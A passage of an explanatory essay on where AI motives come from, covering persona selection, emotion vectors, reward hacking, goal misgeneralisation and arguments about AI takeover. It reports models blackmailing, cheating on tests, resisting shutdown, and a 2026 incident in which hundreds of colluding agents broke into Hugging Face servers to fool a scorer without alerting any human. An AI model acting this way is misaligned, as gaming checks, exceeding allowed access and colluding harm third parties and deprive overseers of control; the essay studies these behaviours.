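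The last and most original step in Heylighen's argument concerns how an intelligence decides what to ignore. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of about 60 turns, the length Heylighen assumes, has 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup>. No computer could examine them all, and the real world has far more possibilities than a chessboard. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Any working intelligence has to ignore nearly everything, and in animals values decide what is worth attention. Heylighen thinks language models escape the problem because they have learned from people what is relevant. A machine that judged every step only by the number of paperclips would lose this sense of relevance and have too many possibilities to consider. To remove every obstacle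 to its plans, it would have to prepare for rust, termites, sunspots, burrowing rodents and endless other threats.

This is a serious answer to Arbital's challenge to explain why good shortcuts should exist for some goals and not for others. It establishes that an intelligent machine needs a filter, but not that the filter has to consist of human values. Chess is a counterexample as well as an example, because networks that started from random settings have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games. They learned which moves deserved attention only from winning and losing.

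Heylighen could reply that chess has fixed rules, and that nobody can repeat real-world situations millions of times to find out what works. Human text is the only readily available record of what works there. That is a good reason to expect that developers will keep using it, and that AGIs will therefore know what people care about. But a con artist also knows what people care about, and an AGI could likewise use human values to work out what is relevant while having some other goal.

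The argument about obstacles would also imply that people can't pursue power. People have seized countries without first listing everything that could go wrong. They dealt with problems as they came up, and a machine could do that too.

### The character and the network

If a model has learned the values of both saints and murderers from the same text, something must determine whose values it expresses to users. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explain this with what they call the persona selection model. They propose that a network learns to simulate a huge range of characters in pre-training, because predicting what people will write requires some model of what they believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't claim credit for the basic idea, which several other researchers had proposed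 earlier.

Marks and colleagues illustrate the first part with a story that a network continued before any post-training. Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job, and doesn't know he wants it too. The network had David write a lukewarm reference that left her with little chance. To write this, it had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author. They think it is risky to talk about the network's beliefs and goals, but sensible to talk about the Assistant's, just as readers talk about what David wants.

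The theory predicts that training a model to give a certain answer will shift it towards the sort of character who would give that answer, even in situations unrelated to the training. Researchers have found this effect. Models that learned to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. The theory also offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in general. The broad misbehaviour no longer appears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even when most of the code stays the same. Writing bad code on request is not evidence of a bad character, just as a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act rather than to bully.

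In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", but never on examples of Pangolin's answers. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German. Learning a fact about a character had changed how the model played that character.

Marks and colleagues also collect cases in which assistants behave as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon. Its developers probably did not train it to do this on purpose, since its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

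The evidence from training is stronger than these anecdotes. Articles about sugar often say "our ancestors", so a system could pick up the phrase without simulating anyone. A link between old bird names and the number of states is much harder to explain without something like a character that connects them.

Some evidence comes from features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity that correspond to concepts. Certain features become active when people in ordinary text are flattering someone, keeping secrets or being sarcastic. If researchers activate these features artificially, the Assistant starts to behave the same way. Another study found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it separates helpful, professional people from others. Post-training creates some new features,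 but in one comparison they made up less than 1 per cent of the total. Marks and colleagues warn that this figure could mislead, because features from pre-training may be easier to find.

Assistants also make mistakes that no person would make. Models that are good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said no, then said it was correct, and apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to an author with limited skill, trying and failing to portray a sensible character. That is plausible for these examples, but it makes the theory rather hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the character and strange behaviour can be explained as bad writing. They do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against the theory.

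If the theory is right, AI systems that learn motives from humans may still be dangerous, but their dangerous motives should be ones that people recognise. Marks and colleagues mention ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. They suggest that if the Assistant came to believe that humans had mistreated it, the network might portray it as resenting its developer or humanity as a whole.

### Whether anything lies behind the character

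Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has any agency of its own, by which they roughly mean preferring some future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring those states about. At one extreme, the network could be like an alien creature, which researchers call a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could one day stop. At the other extreme, it could be like an operating system that has no goals of its own but runs a simulation in which the Assistant does.

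An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose that a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened and Alice is never asked, so neither lies, but the system as a whole deceives the user. The system can therefore have a motive, in the thin sense, that no character has.

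In one experiment, researchers wrote the start of a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a calculation about dice, and tails means a program to work out how to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The bias appeared across 50 versions of the message. Before post-training, the same network typically gave the two results about equal odds.

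The user is speaking in that message, so a network that only predicted text, and expressed the Assistant's preferences only in the Assistant's own lines, should have no reason to favour heads. The network may have acquired the preference itself. It may have learned to tell stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against the strictest version of the view that the network is a neutral simulator.

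Other observations suggest that present models are unlikely to be alien agents behind a human mask. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting, it added several lines of technical data, as if the words were part of a computer file. Nothing in the output suggested that a hidden agent was using the opportunity to pursue its goals.

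Marks and colleagues think training can more easily adapt the characters a network already has than build a new agent from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into different limbs in different animals. But the networks that learned chess through self-play show that reinforcement learning can build goal-directed behaviour without starting from human characters. Developers are using more and more reinforcement learning, which Marks and colleagues expect to create opportunities for agency outside the character. They had not noticed their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they describe that as an impression.

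### Emotion concepts at work

Sofroniew and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied human emotion concepts, starting with 171 words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who feels that emotion. They recorded the network's internal activity on the stories, averaged it for each emotion, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in unemotional text. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which is a direction in the network's activity that represents the concept.

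The vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. In one message, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the rest of the cheerful message stayed the same.

Next they tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They listed 64 activities, asked the model to choose between every pair, and turned the results into ratings like those of chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then added an emotion vector to the network's activations while it processed some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points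 on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

They also applied the vectors in the blackmail test, using an earlier version of the model because the finished one too often recognised that it was in a test. A small push towards "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent, and an equally small push towards "calm" lowered it to zero. A small push towards anger increased blackmail, but a large one led the model to tell the whole company about the affair and so lose its leverage, as a furious person might. Pushes towards "happy" and "sad" both made blackmail less common, so the effect does not depend only on whether the mood is good or bad.

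Desperation had a similar effect on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could report this or cheat, for example by writing code that works only on the numbers in the test. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when pushed strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when pushed strongly towards it. In some of these runs, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

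Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" but take no position on whether the model feels anything. The experiments are good evidence that something like human motivation affects the model's choices, but they cover a single model, and the company that makes it ran them. The researchers say that many other things, some human-like and some not, also influence behaviour such as blackmail. Artificially pushing the model along a vector shows what that vector can do, but is weaker evidence of how often it matters in ordinary use.

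Much of this seems to come from pre-training. When the researchers gave the pre-trained network the same pairs of activities, its preferences were highly correlated with those of the finished model, except that the finished model liked harmful and unsafe activities less. In this case at least, most of the preferences came from human text, and the developers added an aversion to doing harm.

### Thinking like a person and wanting what a person wants

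The same study contains evidence both for and against the model's thinking being human-like. The researchers compared their vectors with people's ratings of emotions from another study, using the 45 emotions that both studies covered. The main way the vectors differ from one another closely matches how pleasant people find each emotion, with a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match). The second main way they differ matches how intense people find each emotion, with a correlation of 0.66. So the model organises emotions roughly as people do.

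In the second, the model gives a human answer by what seems to be a non-human method. A person's anger lasts for a while and affects hormones and muscle tension, even when the person is thinking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record of a character's emotion in the network's activity and did not find a convincing one. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the words that come next. In sixteen invented scenarios, two people had different emotions and a later sentence mentioned them both again. When the text returned to a person who was calm, the "calm" vector became active again. The network probably does this through attention, which retrieves information from any earlier part of the text, so it can tell who is calm as well as a reader could without keeping anything like a mood.

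Neither finding settles what motives the model has. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that a much simpler program that only records how words relate to each other would organise emotions similarly, and nobody would credit that program with human motives. The vectors also respond in the same way to the emotions of the user, the Assistant and people in stories. They are part of what the network has learned about people, which a system could use to comfort or frighten someone.

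A model that works by an unfamiliar method may still have familiar goals. For example, a machine could look up a friend's distress in a transcript and then do exactly what a kind person would do. Carlsmith's point about image classifiers also applies here.

The model's choices are better evidence about its motives. The coin toss and the ratings of activities both show consistent preferences, most of which a decent person would share, but they don't show which of these preferences the model holds for their own sake. Claude may rate fraud so low because of what fraud does to old people, or because post-training rewarded it for refusing to help with crime. Both explanations predict the same answer in the test, but they could predict different behaviour in a situation unlike anything in training.

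### Culture, competition and later machines

Current models may have human-like motives mainly because of how developers now make them. Two arguments about what would happen to the motives of a more capable machine reach different conclusions.

The physicist David Deutsch has argued that any AGI would be a person, whatever it was made of. In *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, he identifies general intelligence with the ability to create new explanations, which he thought no existing program had. In his view, a mind with that ability could criticise its own ideas, including its values, so no programmer could set them permanently. It would grow up in human culture, as children do, and take part in the same arguments about good and bad ideas.

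If Deutsch is right, a paperclip maximiser that can explain everything except why it should make paperclips isn't a general intelligence. But people who share a culture can have very different motives, and some who grew up in the same street have ended up on opposite sides of civil wars. Deutsch also has to answer Häggström's question of what standard a mind uses to criticise its own goals. A child's hunger, affection and need for approval affect which of its culture's ideas it finds attractive, but a machine might study the same culture without having any of them.

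*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, predicts motives that are neither human nor arbitrary. It accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But it argues that when self-improving agents compete, those whose goals favour becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open should have an advantage over those with a fixed, petty goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who thought selection pushes every agent towards self-preservation and the pursuit of resources.

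The argument relies on the claim that a petty goal takes effort to keep. "Paperclip" is a rough human category, so a machine would have to keep working out what counted as one as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make it more effective but less devoted. A rival that valued intelligence directly would have neither problem. The essay also gives the example of humans, in whom evolution produced a desire for status and a taste for exploring the next valley. With intelligence, these led to rockets and pure mathematics.

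Häggström replies that a maximiser would refuse to change its goal because changing it would mean fewer paperclips. This doesn't answer the argument, because selection can remove agents that refuse to change. The argument is weak because keeping the goal seems to put a maximiser at only a small disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser can pursue intelligence as an instrumental goal as vigorously as a rival that loves intelligence for its own sake, and keeping a definition of paperclips up to date seems a small burden for a machine that can take over a galaxy. The essay grants that instrumental goals could produce the same behaviour for a time, but it doesn't estimate the size of the disadvantage. Humans also haven't outgrown their original motives, since they still like sugar even after building rockets.

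Competition also may not favour intelligence. One reader of the essay noted that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggested that agents that need few resources, copy themselves and change quickly might beat a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. The author also concedes that a machine with a stupid goal might win early and suppress all its rivals, but argues that holding on to power would still take great intelligence. That is true, but the machine could have that intelligence and still keep its goal.

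So far, developers and customers have done most of the selection among AI systems, picking the ones they find useful. Heylighen warns against letting AI agents copy themselves, because if the copies varied, selection would favour those that spread best, whether or not they were useful to people. They might start to compete with humans for electricity. Over many generations of copying, such agents could lose the motives they had first learned from people.

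## How goals that nobody chose arise in training

Ordinary training can give an AI system motives that nobody chose, because it strengthens whatever in the model led to a high score, whether or not the developers intended it. This can happen even if the system never copies itself or competes.

### A reward that measures the wrong thing

People often can't measure what they really want from an AI system, so they measure something close to it, which researchers call a proxy. A developer who wants working software might count how many tests it passes. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking as improving a proxy score through shortcuts instead of solving the intended task. The game-playing systems did this when they circled endlessly to collect points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in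 effect did it when it wrote code that worked only on the numbers in the test.

Choosing a proxy that ranks results in the right order isn't enough to avoid the problem. Suppose an agent fixes bugs, and its results have the following values to the user and scores on an automatic test.

| Result | Value to the user | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete fix | 10 | 10 |
| Partial fix | 9 | 1 |
| No fix | 0 | 0 |

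The best and worst results for the user also get the highest and lowest scores on the test. A steady agent that always delivers a partial fix gives the user 9, while an erratic agent that delivers a complete fix half the time and nothing the other half gives the user an average of 5. On the test, the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent averages 5, so training on the test would favour the erratic agent and leave the user worse off.

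Skalse and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises. They call a pair of rewards unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise one while lowering the other. When a system can mix its behaviours in any proportions, as the erratic agent does, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable only if one of them gives all behaviour the same score or both rank every possible mixture identically. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the system has only a limited set of behaviours to choose from. The theorem shows that almost any proxy leaves room for hacking, but it doesn't show whether a particular system will find the opportunity.

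*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to correct reward hacking by agents in simple grid worlds. It attributes the problem to optimising proxies with capable models, whatever the details of the training. Deng and colleagues found that the details can make some difference. When they trained models on mathematical problems, the changes to a model's parameters shifted direction much more in runs that led to hacking than in runs without it. Hacking started later when they confined the changes to the directions seen in runs without hacking. These findings are compatible, since delaying hacking is much easier than preventing it entirely.

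Long tasks make errors in the reward more serious. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback may reward a model for appearing correct, and that even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before anybody notices. Developers can score each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer, which helps in mathematics, where someone can check each step. But an agent could pursue the wrong objective through a series of sensible steps, and nobody has shown that scoring the steps would reveal this.

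In a recent, harmless case, OpenAI's models began putting more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI traces the habit partly to its training of an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. A reward meant to pick out good answers had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of the responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the other modes. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to those modes. OpenAI has since switched off the personality and removed the faulty reward.

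The models picked up a taste for creatures such as goblins without needing to know anything about the reward. A system could also learn a more flexible goal from a faulty reward, which is to satisfy the scorer. It would then try to work out how to do that in each new task. Developers can remove the taste for goblins by finding the one reward that produced it, but the goal of satisfying the scorer could reappear wherever the system expected to be scored.

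### A goal that fits the training but not the world

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

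The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Training had reinforced whatever led to the coin, and running right had always led to it. Running right also seems to have been easier to learn than looking for a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or gives more frequent signs that the system is doing well.

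An agent that fell into the lava would also have scored badly, but that would have been incompetence. The CoinRun agent kept its skills and used them to go to the wrong place, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. To distinguish the two failures formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what a system did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ (tau) is the record of the system's actions and their results. The left side is the probability of that record if the system is an agent pursuing some goal, averaged over the goals it might have. The right side is its probability if the system is a device that follows no goal. If the left side is usually larger and the system still earns little reward, it is competently pursuing something other than what its designers wanted. These probabilities are very hard to calculate, and the researchers did so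 only in a small grid world.

The goal an agent has learned is also hard to identify. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, since it had always found the coin beside one. Further tests supported "move right" over "move to the wall", but researchers could run them because the game is tiny and they could change it freely.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere and came to pursue the coin correctly, although it received no information about rewards in those levels.

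These remedies work when someone knows what to vary. In a game with one coin, the coin's position is an obvious thing to vary. A developer who wants an assistant to be honest would have to think of everything that usually accompanies honesty in the training examples, such as sounding confident or agreeing with the person who gives the scores, and then find cases where honesty and these traits do not occur together.

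*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may give a system the wrong goal when two goals produce identical behaviour in every training situation but different behaviour elsewhere. The paper calls this goal-environment ambiguity. In one of its examples, a system trained to predict whether computer code is correct could instead learn to predict whether code looks correct, and nobody would notice until it was given code written to mislead. More training of the same sort wouldn't help, because every example would fit both goals equally well.

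The CoinRun experiment used one game and one stage of training, whereas a language model goes through several stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when agents learn one goal after another. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes, then gave some of them a second stage of training with a different object. In the main experiment, they tested each of 108 agents with 276 pairs of objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

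Nothing in the training determined what an agent should do when it had to choose between two objects, so it might have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict its choices:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If object A's score is 1 higher than object B's, the scores predict that the agent will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. If B's score is also 1 higher than C's, they predict that the agent will choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent with inconsistent preferences, such as one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs that Brown and Young had not used to calculate them. The agents had acquired fairly consistent preferences about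 objects that they had never had to compare in training.

Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after the second stage of training, even when those features were irrelevant to the second goal. If both goals shared a feature, such as a colour, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

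Brown and Young's agents mostly favoured shape over colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, colour mattered more. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line picked a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Which feature an agent comes to favour seems to depend on details of the network and the maze that nobody chose for that purpose. Even so, Brown and Young could predict their agents' preferences quite well from their training history, using a simple model. If something similar worked for language models, developers might be able to foresee unwanted goals, but nobody yet knows whether it would, because these agents were tiny networks that chose between coloured shapes.

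### A means that becomes an end

Many goals require the same intermediate steps, and a system that earns rewards by taking those steps may come to value them for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues produced a simple case of this in a maze of keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, but keys earned nothing by themselves. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent did well by collecting as many keys as it could.

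The researchers then reversed the proportions. With, say, five chests and ten keys, an agent needs only five keys and should open the chests as soon as it can. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys earned it nothing and delayed its rewards. Training had reinforced picking up keys because they let the agent open chests, and it kept picking them up even when it had more than it could use.

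A human miser similarly starts out wanting money for what it can buy and ends up living on bread and water with a full bank account. But the miser has thoughts about money, whereas the agent was a simple network that turned the picture on the screen into a move. It had a motive in the thin sense that it favoured keys, but this may have been just a habit. A more sophisticated agent might also collect extra keys because it wrongly expected to need them. It would stop once someone told it that it didn't need them, but an agent that wanted keys for themselves would not.

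Carlsmith calls such goals "terminalized" instrumental goals and mentions power and survival as possible examples. Those are the most worrying candidates because they help with almost any task, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence. If a model trained on thousands of different tasks does better whenever it keeps its access to files and tools, training could reinforce keeping access in general. Carlsmith thinks a drive like this might explain some tests in which models resisted being shut down, but the models might instead have resisted to finish their tasks, or because they were playing characters who didn't want to die.

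### The argument from evolution

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people should expect current methods in general to produce unintended goals. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI for over two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) claims that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome of building one with anything like present methods is human extinction.

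Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection, which favoured genes that led to more surviving offspring and, over millions of years, produced a general intelligence. If training reliably produced minds that wanted whatever it selected for, humans would want above all to have as many descendants as possible. Instead they want sweet food, sex, friends and many other things that used to go with having descendants. For most of human history, a liking for sweet things led people to ripe fruit and the energy in it. Now people drink sweetened water with no calories and use contraception, although they understand what both do. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison, and point out that "eat rich food" is a much easier goal to learn than "maximize fitness", because an animal eats every day but can't tell for years how many descendants it will have.

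In Carlsmith's account of the book, the rest of the argument goes roughly as follows. Training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives because they happened to produce high-scoring behaviour. While the AI is weak and its situation resembles training, these drives lead it to do more or less what people want. When it becomes much more powerful, or meets situations unlike those in training, they lead it to do other things. With so many drives, at least one will probably be open-ended, meaning that the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. A superintelligence with an open-ended drive would have a reason to take control of everything, including what people need to live.

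The number of drives matters to this argument. Suppose each drive independently has a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended. The chance that an AI has at least one open-ended drive would then be 5 per cent with one drive and about 92 per cent ($1 - 0.95^{50}$) with 50. The 5 per cent is invented for illustration, and drives that come from the same training may not be independent. But the calculation shows why a tangle of drives would be worse than a single strange goal, and why Carlsmith asks whether there would be a tangle. He thinks training could, for example, produce an AI that cares only about some odd version of reward, and he does not find a strong argument in the book for expecting many drives.

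Evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a general intelligence that wants another, but how often this happens is much less clear from a single case. Unlike natural selection, training has developers who can intervene if they notice an unintended goal in time. When human ancestors began to like sweet things, nobody was there to notice that this wasn't the same as wanting children and to add corrective examples, like the 2 per cent of levels with misplaced coins.

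### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith wrote his essay shortly before he was due to start work at Anthropic, and he shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry. His first reply is that evolution could not have given our ancestors the goal of genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. People worked out what genetic fitness was only long after their motives had formed. A language model does learn concepts like honesty early, so training can attach motives to them, whereas evolution could only use things like sweetness and pain. Carlsmith also notes that fairly basic training has made models behave in human-like ways, and that they mostly still do in at least somewhat new situations.

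This difference between the two cases makes a good outcome more likely than the comparison with evolution suggests, but not certain. A model that has the concept of honesty also has the concept of seeming honest, and feedback that rewards the appearance of correctness will favour seeming honest. Brown and Young found that early values persist, which would help if a model acquired good values early but would make bad ones just as hard to remove.

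Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about AI often count the evidence on one side only. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved bizarrely in 2023, they took it as a sign that AI is hard to control, but they didn't take the many chatbots that behave well as a sign that it is easier. He is right that both should count, though they need not count equally. The CoinRun agent behaved perfectly on every training level, yet nobody could tell from those successes what it would do when the coin moved. Good behaviour in a really new situation is better evidence, but Carlsmith expects Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the situations that matter most, where an AI could take over, are newer than any so far.

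His second reply concerns the misbehaviour researchers had already seen. By late 2025, AI models had deceived people, hidden their abilities and resisted shutdown in tests. In nearly all these cases, he says, they seemed to be trying to be helpful or harmless, finish a task, play a recognisable character, or perhaps survive or gain power. He had not seen a worrying case of an AI turning on its developers in pursuit of a goal that seemed especially strange, though he adds that this "could change fast."

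The third reply is the most important, because it would still apply if AI systems did have strange motives. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if a superintelligence pursued its long-term goals as hard as it could. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that the result could be terrible if those goals were even slightly wrong. But he thinks developers should instead build a system that follows instructions and refuses to "go rogue" (to resist shutdown or take over the world, for example). Such a system could be quite strange in other ways and still be safe enough, as long as it turned down those options whenever it had them.

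Carlsmith has in mind a system that follows instructions much as some people follow a rule against lying. Before speaking, such a person asks whether what they are about to say is a lie, and if it is they don't say it, even if the truth will cause them to tell five lies next week. They aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. The system would likewise check each action against its instructions, and would do what it was told even if that led to someone shutting it down. An open-ended desire for more resources would make such a system rebel only if that desire outweighed its reluctance to break the rules and its wish to avoid the consequences of failing. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares overlook this because they imagine an AI so dominant that it has almost nothing to lose by taking over.

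He makes substantial concessions. He allows that current systems may well have strange motives, and he calls some of the models' reasoning in tests "fairly creepy". Strange motives also make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation. People want AI to carry out projects that last for years, so at least some systems will have long-term goals, which give them some reason to seek power. A system that wants something badly may also find a plan that its rules don't quite forbid but that is nearly as bad as one they do. He thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this might work, but he shares their alarm that anyone might have to try it.

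### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was far more serious than any case Carlsmith considered. OpenAI was testing the agents with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents were trying to achieve. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

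OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that a mistake in the test's design had made impossible. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They broke in to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that when she joined the investigation, she expected to find that they had broken in to steal the answers.

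METR used AI models to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
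| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive of about 60 per cent of the agents was to understand or reach the scorer, and for roughly 30 per cent it was to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check this sorting in detail. The agents also read one another's messages, so 97 agents with the same reason are much weaker evidence than if each had arrived at it independently.

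The agents wanted to know how they would be marked, which is a familiar human motive. Students ask for old exam papers, and some try to find out what the examiner likes. But the agents wanted this as a means to passing, so whether they had an alien goal depends on why they wanted to pass. Students want to pass to get a degree, a job or their parents' approval. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted its answer, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents hoped to gain anything afterwards.

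The agents may have wanted to pass for its own sake, which is what we would expect from training that rewards passing. Even that isn't clearly alien, because people spend whole weekends trying to beat a high score in a video game. Or they may have wanted to finish the task and counted it as finished only when the scorer passed it. Both goals would lead to the same behaviour here, though the difference would matter in other situations. The lack of proportion seems least human, since few people would break into a company to pass a practice test that brought them nothing. According to METR, OpenAI was not running the kind of check the agents were trying to fool, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

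The agents' behaviour towards one another is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn something about the scorer. Others pressed them to go through with it, and Cotra describes this pressure as "very human". One agent that had agreed to an experiment hesitated to give up its remaining time, but decided that fairness favoured going ahead. Many of the volunteers, though, thought they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag. One reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agents might have learned to help teammates from human text, or earlier training might have rewarded cooperation. METR could not say, because it did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has said that its agents had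 been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so training could have rewarded the habit, but that is a guess.

Carlsmith's second reply still holds on this evidence. The agents aimed to cheat on a test and help their peers, and a human reader can follow their reasoning fairly easily. None of the reasons METR lists is hostility to people. But recognisable motives are much less reassuring than they might have seemed in 2025, because wanting to pass a test was enough to make the agents attack a real company. Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacking of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is her judgement, and there is no agreed way to measure such a distance, but the scale of the agents' cooperation was new.

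The incident is a bigger problem for Carlsmith's third reply, which depends on systems refusing to go rogue. He suggests that short-term goals should be less dangerous because they leave too little time for power to become useful. Passing a test is a short-term goal, but some of these agents ran for days, and 66 of the 100 sought shared infrastructure or login details. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. At least one refused to take part, but most carried on. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" to justify carrying on.

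The agents did follow some rules. One asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person into giving access, and the first agent dropped the idea. METR thinks the first agent probably took part in the attack on Hugging Face anyway. This is close to the failure Carlsmith worried about, in which a system respects one prohibition and reaches the same end by other means. A system safe in his sense would have refused, or at least told somebody. In about 1,300 records of the agents' work, METR found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

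## What it would mean to regard humanity as a disease

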